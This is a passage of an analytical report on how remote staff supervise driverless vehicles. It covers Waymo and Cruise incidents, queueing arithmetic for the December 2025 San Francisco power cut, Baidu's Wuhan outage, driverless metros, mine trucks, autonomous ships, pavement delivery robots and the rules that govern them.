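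These possibilities call for different fixes. If the cars never requested help, more agents or better-trained agents would have made no difference. If they requested it while driving at full speed, they should slow down or leave the freeway while they wait, because the agent needs time to understand the scene.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have closed that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet once the first car had gone in. Amazon's second drone hit the crane in Arizona because nobody stopped it from taking off. Waymo has not disclosed how far apart its three cars were, so there may not have been time to stop the second or the third.

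Passengers might notice errors that a car doesn't detect. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a construction zone in a Waymo car in May, told CBS News that he could see the signs, lights and police in the distance while the car was speeding up. Tesla's remote staff respond to requests from riders as well as from cars. A control centre that treated riders' calls as possible safety alarms would have information that doesn't depend on the car's interpretation. This wouldn't help with empty cars, like the one in Austin.

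In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomes the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also thinks losing airport journeys will hurt Waymo's business. That gives the company a strong reason to find the cause, and perhaps to describe it as favourably as possible.

### Cruise and the missing half of the story

Regulators can establish what remote staff knew and did only if the company gives them the records. Cruise set a poor example on 2 October 2023.

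That night in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph and seriously injuring her. Cruise's engineers had meant this manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition after a collision, but in this case staying still would have been much safer.

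The car began pulling over within seconds, so remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent it. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate the company's conduct, reported that the control centre soon received a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The firm also reported that a longer video showed all of it, and that many employees knew what had happened before Cruise met regulators the next day.

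At those meetings Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, the longer video over an unreliable internet connection. They did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had relied on the video to show it, while the DMV said Cruise had shown it only the first part. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November 2024 Cruise admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a fine of $500,000. General Motors, its owner, gave up on the robotaxi business the following month.

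When a driverless car has hit someone and stopped, a remote operator can help most by looking under and around it before it moves again. The car can usually wait for that. Roughly this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl ran out between two stopped vehicles near a school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately in its lane. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the roadside.

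Yet Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. It doesn't explain how a car first makes sure that nobody is underneath. A stationary car on a freeway may cause a second crash, so moving without waiting is sometimes justified. But after hitting a pedestrian on a city street, a car should by default stay still until a person has looked.

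### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo's best argument is its safety record. The company told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming a reduction of 95 per cent. Potter also gives Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

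Waymo made these comparisons itself, but the differences are so large that moderate errors in the method would not reverse them. The comparisons are weaker evidence about deaths, because deaths are rare. Across all American driving, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles, so even at that rate one would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

The figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody, such as the incidents involving school buses in Austin and closed lanes on Route 101. Scripps News cites a CNN analysis from June 2026 that found hundreds of reports of robotaxis making dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. The low injury rate and the reports can both be accurate, since most illegal manoeuvres don't end in a crash.

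People were available to help throughout those 127 million miles, so the figures measure the cars and their staff together. The agents may prevent many crashes by guiding cars out of bad positions, or they may have almost no effect on crashes and mainly save passengers from waiting. They may even cause some harm through wrong answers. The 90 per cent figure is consistent with any of these, so it supports neither Waymo's claim that the agents' role is minor nor Markey's suspicion that the cars depend on them.

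Waymo could find out fairly easily how much the safety of its cars depends on its remote agents. The software often resolves a question while an agent is still looking at it. If the agent finishes answering anyway, the company has two independent answers and could check afterwards which was right. It could also replay recorded requests in simulation to see what the car would have done without an answer. If the car would nearly always have waited safely, the agents mostly provide convenience. If it would sometimes have driven into danger, the agents are part of what makes the cars safe, and Waymo should have to justify their number, training and working hours as carefully as it justifies its brakes.

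## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's remote agents can usually answer within seconds because few cars send requests at the same time. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and far more cars than usual sent the agents the same request at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, says the cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and then take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But sometimes a car sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the reply. The agents fell behind on these requests, and the waiting cars blocked streets that were already jammed.

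### The afternoon and evening

Most of the times in this section come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. They are Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without much trouble |
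| 2.20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| About 3.00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power; 911 dispatchers start phoning its hotline |
| About 5.00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5.28 | Emergency staff report a Waymo car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.43 | Dispatchers report another Waymo car blocking a crew on its way to a fire; at 5.53 they are still on hold |
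| About 5.55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6.00 to 8.00 | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of over two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie then contacted the company himself. The city's emergency director said Lurie got through almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* (2026), which summarises a Fast Company investigation, says that Lurie also struggled to get through, and that Waymo stopped the service after he wrote to its co-chief executive.

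The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo therefore had six months' notice that emergency staff couldn't rely on the hotline.

### Counting the stoppages

Waymo at first refused to say how often its cars had stopped, but disclosed the figure at the end of January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop where a car can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

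More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. The company also points out that some cars stopped because of ordinary congestion, not dark signals.

The city counted differently and found 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved a Waymo car blocking a bus or tram, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders recorded that they had moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city's figures are almost certainly too low, because dispatchers and drivers had more urgent work than filling in reports.

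Neither set of figures shows how long the cars blocked traffic, and Waymo declined to say at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March. A few dozen half-hour stops at busy junctions could have done much more harm than a thousand stops of two and a half minutes.

### How the queue builds up

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help, so the numbers here are illustrative. If 1,000 cars share 70 agents and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, the agents can give at most 140 answers a minute.

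Each car alternates between driving for Z minutes and waiting R minutes for an answer. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, says that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each spends there. Here the "things" are the N cars, the rate is X answers a minute, and one round takes R + Z minutes. So N = X(R + Z), which gives:

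R = N/X − Z

If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, the agents receive about 49 requests a minute. They have plenty of spare capacity, so the response time R is only the half-minute it takes to answer. If a power cut makes each car request help after one minute of driving, X rises to its limit of 140 requests a minute, and R becomes 1,000/140 − 1, or about 6 minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Time to an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
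|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 49 | 0.5 minutes | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 0.5 minutes | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 2 minutes | 140 | 5.1 minutes | 720 |
| 1 minute | 140 | 6.1 minutes | 860 |

The agents cope until the driving time falls to about six and a half minutes. Up to that point, the wait hardly changes even as requests nearly double from 49 to 95 a minute. The queue then grows quickly, which fits Waymo's account of an afternoon without notable problems followed by a sudden backlog at about 5 p.m.

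The example has one agent for every 14 cars, much more generous staffing than the one for every 43 or so that Waymo's figures imply. The ratio is the same in every row of the table, whether 24 cars are waiting or 860. It is a useful guide to staffing only while cars need help for unrelated reasons. If 1,000 cars request help independently, at an average of 49 requests a minute in total, the number in any one minute will usually be between about 35 and 63, and will almost never reach 140 by chance. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason, so the averages from ordinary days no longer apply.

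The real evening was much milder than the scenario in the last row. At 140 long waits a minute, the cars would have exceeded Waymo's total of 1,593 stops in less than 12 minutes.

The number of dark signals seems too small to explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer within a single hour, that would have been about 117 requests a minute, which 70 agents could handle at 30 seconds each. Waymo may have had fewer agents on duty in December than the 70 it reported in February, or fewer with the right certificate, and they were also serving other cities. The answers may have taken longer than 30 seconds. Gridlock probably led to other requests too, and some cars may have sent another request when the scene changed before they could move.

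In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests another possibility. He notes that the industry often has poor systems for sorting, queueing and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays far longer than a staff shortage alone would. He was speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo gave its explanation. The arithmetic makes his suggestion more plausible, but only Waymo's records could confirm it.

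### What would have shortened the wait

The same formula gives a rough test of the possible remedies. Each starts from the worst case, with 1,000 cars, 70 agents and one minute of driving between requests:

| Change | Time to an answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 5.1 minutes |
| Cars ask a tenth as often | 0.5 minutes |
| Half the cars leave the road | 2.6 minutes |
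| Twice as many agents | 2.6 minutes |
| 333 agents | 0.5 minutes |
| One answer serves five cars at the same junction | 0.5 minutes |

Reducing requests slightly does little to shorten the wait, because each extra minute a car drives between requests takes only a minute off it. The queue disappears if the reduction is large enough. Waymo chose to reduce requests, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic signals.

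How safe this update is depends on whether agents sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of somebody. If they did, the update removes a safeguard on the days when junctions are most chaotic. If they nearly always agreed that a car could go, the confirmations mostly wasted time. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how often agents said no, but it has not done so.

Taking cars off the road works best early. In the example, the agents can serve only about 210 cars without a queue, so nearly 800 would have to be withdrawn. A car stuck at a junction can't return until an agent helps it, and it may need help again at other dark signals on the way. That may be why reports to the city peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service.

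Extra staff would help, but 333 agents is nearly five times the normal number, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company can increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand. His colleague Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, said Waymo had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added. It is hard to give Jain's claim much weight, because the supply fell short in December.

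Treating cars as a group may be the cheapest remedy. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five are in line and the agents answer the last one first, it still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can. One agent who looked at the whole junction could release the front car first, or give all five the same permission to take turns. The last row of the table assumes this works perfectly for every car, but cars scattered across the city would still need separate answers.

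Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Reordering the queue can ensure that a car in front of an ambulance doesn't wait the longest, although it doesn't shorten the average wait.

### Safe alone, a hazard in numbers

Waiting at a dark junction with hazard lights on is a sensible design for a single car, because waiting is usually safer than guessing and other drivers can go round it. But six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf that night, according to GSMinfo, and seven more closed a road at Alamo Square. Seven cars stopped in a narrow street block all other traffic, including tow trucks.

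Engineers normally judge a minimal risk condition for one vehicle at a time. Smith wants the SAE's definition to set a minimum standard, so that not every standstill qualifies. A car at SAE level 4 has to reach a minimal risk condition without help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

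His argument is persuasive for San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and did so in the great majority of cases. A time limit would have let them use that ability when no agent answered. After waiting a minute, a car could have crossed if it detected a clear gap, or otherwise turned off and parked. This would have capped the wait no matter how few agents were free, but it has the same drawback as the blackout marker if the agents' answers sometimes prevented a crash.

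### A failure of management?

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

Waymo first replied that the power failure had been significant and that the company had "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout. The hotline records make the second claim hard to accept, and in March Cooper took full responsibility for the "communication gaps". He said service was suspended late because Waymo's protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it didn't immediately cancel trips in progress. That is a good reason not to leave passengers at the roadside in the dark, but it doesn't justify accepting new ones. Waymo also said that the utility's estimates for restoring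 power had been too optimistic. This is a better excuse, but an operator that relies on an estimate being right has no margin if it's wrong.

Koopman seems to be mostly right. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now refining them to match its scale. The checks suited a small fleet but stayed in place as it grew, and apparently nobody had done the few minutes of calculation needed to work out what would happen if a large part of the city lost power. Waymo also had no automatic warning for a surge in requests about dark signals, and has since added one.

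Software and management are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase suggests. A car waits indefinitely for an answer because its software tells it to. This only becomes dangerous when there are too few people to answer, and whoever sets the staffing has to know that the cars will wait.

Koopman and Mary Cummings both think companies should meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Cummings as saying that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules in the current proceeding.

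### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Smith had also asked what would have happened if the power cut had taken down the mobile networks. Something similar may have happened three months later in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs more than 1,000 driverless taxis under the name Apollo Go.

Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, which is about a tenth of the fleet. Some stopped on ring roads and elevated highways, and other vehicles rear-ended a few of them. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic, and local media said some were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger said the car's emergency button repeatedly cut him off and he phoned customer service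 more than 20 times before anyone answered (ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

The cause is less certain than some reports imply:

- Wuhan's police blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.
- Apollo Go's customer service spoke of network abnormalities, according to EVMagz.
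- A commentary that July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that this triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. It doesn't say how it knows.

These accounts are consistent with each other. Most likely, the connection or the central computers failed first, and the cars' software then made matters worse by stopping them in live lanes. None of the accounts gives a shortage of remote operators as the cause of the stoppage, though there were plainly too few people to answer passengers afterwards. Baidu doesn't seem to have published its own findings. It is also unclear why only a tenth of the fleet stopped. Perhaps the fault affected only part of the system, or many of the other cars were parked.

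More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but could not have helped a car in Wuhan that had no connection. For a car, the equivalent of a drone's lost-link route is to leave the carriageway and park by itself. A Chinese draft standard from June would require cars to cope on their own when communication or remote assistance fails.

China suspended new permits for driverless cars after the incident, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), and resumed issuing them in July. By 3 August, Apollo Go was operating again in parts of Wuhan.

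### The Fourth of July and the November storm

Waymo's fixes dealt mainly with power cuts, but its next mass stoppage in San Francisco had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes and some ran out of battery. Tow trucks couldn't get through the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. Tow trucks were in short supply, rather than answers from remote staff, and a marker for blacked-out regions was no help. The date and place of the fireworks were known well in advance, so Waymo could have kept most of its cars away.

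In November 2026, with heavy rain and exceptionally high tides on the way, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday the 23rd (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Air traffic managers do much the same when they hold flights at the gate. The pause left people without a ride in bad weather, but it kept the cars from needing help all at once.

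An earthquake could darken the signals and cut the mobile network at the same time, without warning. The cars would then need remote help, as they did in San Francisco, but have no better connection than the cars in Wuhan had. The city has asked the regulator to make companies draw up plans for such emergencies and rehearse them with city staff, on the road if necessary. A rehearsal should include switching off the link to some of the cars to see how many can clear the road without help.

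## Driverless trains, mine trucks, ships and delivery robots

Robotaxis encounter cyclists, ambulances and fallen traffic cones on public streets, so their control centres have to handle unpredictable situations. Other driverless machines run on closed track or private land, and some move too slowly to do much harm. If remote supervision works better in controlled surroundings, the benefit should be clearest in driverless metros.

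### How a driverless metro works

According to Rail UK, the first fully automated line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports 1,686 km of driverless line in 2023, and puts the driverless share of the world's metro length at 9 per cent.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes one such line, the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, which runs for 10.8 km on its own concrete track. One automatic system starts each train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. A second, called automatic train control, sends the train a speed limit based on the position of the train ahead and the state of the track, and brakes the train if it exceeds that limit. Gates along the platform open and close together with the train's doors. The train gets the order to leave only when both are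 shut.

Train control does much the same job as the monitor in run-time assurance, but it needs only the trains' positions and speeds, because the track and the gates keep people out.

Three dispatchers run the line from a control room. One watches the power supply and other equipment, and two watch the trains and stations. They can see every platform on camera, make announcements, operate the gates, and order an emergency stop for one train or all of them. Most stations have no staff and the trains have no crew, so passengers' first contact in an emergency is usually a dispatcher.

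### The train that left backwards

On 1 June 2019 a train at the Shin-Sugita terminus set off in the wrong direction. Eight seconds later it hit the end-of-track buffer at 25 km/h. The buffer was designed for impacts at up to 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The wire that carried the outbound signal to the motor controller had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke on the train's previous outbound trip, at least half an hour earlier. When the controller received no direction signal, it used the last direction in its memory. That was outbound, so the train presumably carried on as normal. The train then returned using a different wire for the inbound signal, and the controller stored inbound as the last direction. At Shin-Sugita the ground equipment ordered the train outbound, but the order never reached the motors, and they ran inbound again.

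The safeguards did not detect the fault because the train reported its direction from another wire, which was intact. The ground equipment therefore recorded that the train was set to go outbound. The speed limit there was 40 km/h, so train control did not brake the train, which was moving at 25 km/h. The station also had a protected zone to stop trains from overrunning, but the train was using the antenna at the train's other end, which reached the zone only as the train crashed.

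The dispatchers received no alarm before the train left. They learnt of the crash from a passenger's call and from their screens, which showed that the emergency brake had come on. Even a dispatcher watching the right platform would have had only a few seconds to notice which way the train was moving and stop it.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to the design process, in which the railway, the train's manufacturer and the equipment suppliers had not properly checked that they understood the specifications the same way. More dispatchers would have made no difference, but a sensor that compared the wheels' actual direction with the direction ordered from the ground probably would have helped.

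### When people have to take over

Dispatchers matter more when the automation has already stopped. On 24 May 2021 both onboard computers failed on an empty driverless train in Kuala Lumpur, and an employee began driving it manually to a point where automatic operation could resume. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) reports that he did not tell the control centre which section of track he was on. According to Malay Mail (2021), the train went north when it should have gone south to the depot. The control centre had been holding another train, with 213 passengers, at a station for about ten minutes, but then let it go without confirming that the first was back under automatic control. The trains collided in a tunnel, seriously injuring more than sixty people.

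With its computers offline, the empty train had lost its usual protection, and staff had to keep it apart from other trains by talking to each other. As Bainbridge would have predicted, they had to do by hand, in an unusual situation, what the equipment normally did.

In Tokyo the same year, a dispatcher had power restored to a train without knowing that it had derailed. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) describes how the dispatcher felt an earthquake on 7 October and ordered every train to stop. One train, travelling at about 49 km/h, came off its track, and eight of its 29 passengers were injured. Safety equipment cut the power. About ten minutes later, the dispatcher had it switched back on so that the train could move to the next station by remote control, but nobody had checked whether the train had derailed. Sparks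 flew from the power rails and smoke entered the cabins, which a passenger reported to the dispatcher over the emergency phone.

Ishida and Ogawa want staff to inspect the line before anyone restores power after a strong earthquake, and they recommend cameras in the cabins. Both measures would give the dispatcher information that doesn't come from the train's own equipment, which is what McDermid asks for. They also want an earthquake warning to stop the trains automatically, which seems right because a dispatcher would only delay the stop.

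### How reliable driverless metros are

Singapore runs driverless lines alongside older ones with staff in the cab, and publishes figures for each. The table gives the average distance, in millions of kilometres, that its trains travel between delays of more than five minutes. The 2025 figures are from the Land Transport Authority's *Performance of Rail Service Reliability* (2026), and the later ones are from The Straits Times' *MRT reliability dipped slightly in October; Circle Line had worst performance* (2026).

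| Line | Driverless? | January to December 2025 | November 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East | Yes | 2.20 | 4.51 |
| Downtown | Yes | 2.79 | 4.18 |
| Circle | Yes | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| Thomson–East Coast (still being extended) | Yes | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| East–West | No | 1.27 | 3.36 |
| North–South | No | 1.10 | 2.49 |

In 2025 the three mature driverless lines did better than the other two, but by October 2026 the Circle Line had fallen to last of the five. These rankings can change easily. The Land Transport Authority's *Introducing Monthly Rail Reliability Reports* (2025) notes that a single delay in August 2025 cut the North East Line's figure from 4.26 million to 2.14 million, presumably because the line had gone from one delay in a year to two. The driverless lines are also newer. The figures suggest that removing the driver does not make a metro less reliable, but they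 can't show that it improves reliability.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion but is not much stronger. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) found that automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour and, on limited data, seemed more reliable. Dubai's driverless metro carried 275.4 million passengers in 2024 with 99.7 per cent punctuality, according to ITU's *Dubai’s self-driving transport strategy*. The Community of Metros found that some lines that could run without staff still put an attendant on every train, often for customer service. The good results on those lines therefore partly reflect whatever the attendants do when something goes wrong.

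Delays are also a poor measure of safety, because the Yokohama crash would count as a single delay in figures like Singapore's. There doesn't seem to be a worldwide injury rate for driverless metros, so the main evidence for their safety is how few serious accidents they have had in more than forty years.

### Mine trucks and ore trains

Rio Tinto runs its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, in north-western Australia, from a centre in Perth about 1,500 km away. The centre opened in 2010 and houses the controllers for the mines, the railway and the ports. Software assigns each driverless truck its destination and route. Controllers in Perth watch the traffic and deal with exceptions, while staff at the mine go out to stopped trucks and change the road layout as digging moves on.

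A loaded haul truck can weigh 500 tonnes, so mines keep people away from it. Driverless trucks work in a marked zone, and anyone entering on foot must first have the trucks stopped. Vehicles with drivers must carry equipment that, like an aircraft's transponder, reports their position to the system that tracks the trucks.

Rio Tinto has said that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours a year more than a truck with a driver, that loading and hauling cost about 15 per cent less, and that the driverless trucks had injured nobody. These are the company's own figures, but the safety claim is plausible, if only because there is no driver in the cab to get hurt.

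The arrangement can fail where crewed and driverless vehicles meet. The Western Australian mines regulator reported a collision in August 2014, at another company's mine, between a driverless truck and a crewed water cart. The truck turned across the cart's path at a junction, detected the cart and braked too late. The cart's driver did not know which way the system would send the truck. Weather can also make the system's assumptions wrong, as it can with any automatic braking. In March 2019 two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain.

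Since 2018 Rio Tinto has also run driverless ore trains, each about 2.4 km long, supervised from Perth. In May 2024 one hit stationary wagons and derailed, but nobody was hurt. As in Kuala Lumpur, the train hit equipment that was not in normal service.

A control centre has options in empty country that it would not have in a city. In November 2018 a BHP ore train ran away after its driver climbed down to inspect it, and it travelled about 90 km with nobody on board. BHP's staff deliberately derailed it by remote control, which was expensive but reasonable in a desert.

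### Ships and their shore control centres

The sea is open to everyone, but people operating ships usually have more time to react. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots (28 km/h) each, starting 10 nautical miles apart, take 20 minutes to meet, so a remote operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene still has time to act.

Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, set out the ways in which people ashore could control a ship without a crew:

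| Mode | What the ship does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | Carries out commands | Makes every decision |
| Directed | Suggests actions | Must approve each one |
| Delegated | Announces what it intends to do | Can veto it within a set time |
| Monitored | Decides, acts and reports | May watch |
| Autonomous | Acts without notifying anyone | Nothing |

A ship may use several of these modes on one voyage, so the operator has to know which one applies. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a heavy ship responds so slowly that someone has to decide early, when the danger may not be obvious yet. International standards allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop from full speed, or 3 km for a 200-metre ship. Near land there is no time to spare. When the container ship Dali lost power in Baltimore in March 2024, it hit a bridge about four minutes later, with a full crew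 and a pilot on board.

Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021), in *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, describe the shore control centre as a back-up. When the software can't solve a navigation problem, the ship goes into a fail-safe state until an operator deals with the problem. They designed a centre in Norway for one operator, who would begin with a single ship and take on more once that had proved safe. To learn how remote staff keep a sense of place, they visited a centre where air traffic controllers run distant airports. The controllers there switched on the sound from the airfield so they could hear the engines.

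The plan assumes continuous supervision from shore. On an ocean crossing, that would mean watching a ship on an empty sea for days, and Mackworth's experiments suggest people would do this badly. Alerts and regular checks would suit the open ocean better, with someone watching closely only near ports and in busy channels.

In 2021 Veitch and colleagues found only a handful of shore control centres, none with a proven way of operating. These centres are hard to certify, partly because their safety depends on which ships they control. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) explains that assessors have treated remote control as one of the ship's functions, so they analyse the centre again for each ship. A company with three centres and ten types of ship could have 30 combinations to assess. The paper proposes a shared database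 of hazards, so that assessors could reuse their work on a centre as long as its connection to the ship is well defined.

Standard methods of risk analysis work better on equipment, whose failures engineers can list and count, than on operators. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which only one method had been used with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. A tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency does better, because analysts use it to work out when the centre would have to step in, what information it would need, and whether the operator's workload and response time would allow it. The classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, has also published a list of skills that remote operators should have, though an operator with all of these skills can still be given too many ships to look after.

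The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025 it was on track to finish a voluntary version in 2026, according to Neurohr and colleagues. The code sets goals and performance standards, and leaves shipowners to show how they will meet them. The IMO planned to learn from a few years of use and bring a mandatory code into force in 2032. That order makes sense while so few control centres exist, but it means the first ones will open under voluntary rules.

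### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots work in surroundings at least as open as a robotaxi's, among pushchairs, dogs and café tables. They can work there because a mistake usually does little damage. Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robot weighs about 35 kg and travels at up to 6 km/h. At that speed it has about 50 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 225,000 for a two-tonne car at 54 km/h. If its software can't handle a situation, the robot can stop and wait for a remote operator.

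Starship says its robots drive themselves 99 per cent of the time. If an operator is involved for the other 1 per cent, the fan-out limit is about 100 robots per person, provided no two robots need help at once. The figure also doesn't show which parts of a trip make up that 1 per cent, which matters because road crossings take up a small part of most trips but probably account for most of the danger. Coco, another delivery company, started with people driving its robots remotely.

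A delivery robot can still cause trouble by stopping. In 2019 a Starship robot in Pittsburgh stood still on the ramp that a wheelchair user needed to get onto the pavement, leaving her in the street as the lights changed. A video from West Hollywood in September 2025 showed a Serve Robotics robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter. Later that year, Chicago residents petitioned the city to suspend its robot trials, describing near misses and blocked pavements. In January 2026 a train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on a railway crossing in Miami.

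In these cases the robot was a hazard even when it hardly moved. Collision counts would miss most of the problem, because a person who has to steer a wheelchair into the road to get past a robot may never touch it. Cities that license these robots should also ask for the number and length of stops on ramps and crossings.

The robots may not stay slow either. Serve has said its newer model can reach 11 mph (18 km/h). At three times the speed, a robot of the same weight would hit someone with nearly nine times the energy.

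### Speed, surroundings and stopping

| | Typical speed | Surroundings | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Up to about 80 km/h | Closed track | Usually, but passengers may need to get out |
| Mine truck | Up to about 60 km/h | Private land, tracked vehicles | Usually |
| Ship | About 30 km/h | Open, crowded near ports | Often not, because it drifts |
| Delivery robot | About 6 km/h, some faster | Open | Usually, but not on ramps or crossings |

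Metros and mines have the best record of working at scale, so controlled surroundings seem to help, mainly by making the automatic protection simpler. Their control room staff have to rescue the machines less often, but are not noticeably better at supervising than anyone else in this field, as the dispatchers in Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur showed.

Several of the worst failures on closed sites involved something outside the automatic system, such as a train under manual control or a water cart whose driver didn't know the truck's route. A metro or a mine has few of these exceptions, so a good control centre can list them and hold other traffic until each one is resolved. This would be harder on a public road, where almost everything is outside the automatic system.

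A delivery robot can cope with open surroundings because it is slow, and a ship can because it usually has time to react. A robotaxi at full speed has neither advantage, and experience in San Francisco showed that it can't always stop safely. Its operator could still borrow from other driverless systems by running it more slowly near people, or by keeping it to a few well-known routes with places to pull over. Either change would make the service less useful, which is presumably why companies prefer to improve the software.

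## What the law requires of remote operations

Robotaxi companies mostly decide for themselves how slowly their cars drive near people and how many staff they employ to help them. Governments have begun to regulate remote staff, but few of their rules are more than five years old:

| Place | Main rules | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | State regulations on testing and deployment | In force |
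| Texas | State licensing and emergency plans | New in 2026 |
| United States (federal) | No standard for remote staff | A senator has announced a bill |
| Germany | Act of 2021 and ordinance of 2022 on technical supervisors; ordinance of 2025 on remote driving | In force, the last as a five-year trial |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but planned to take full effect only in late 2027 |
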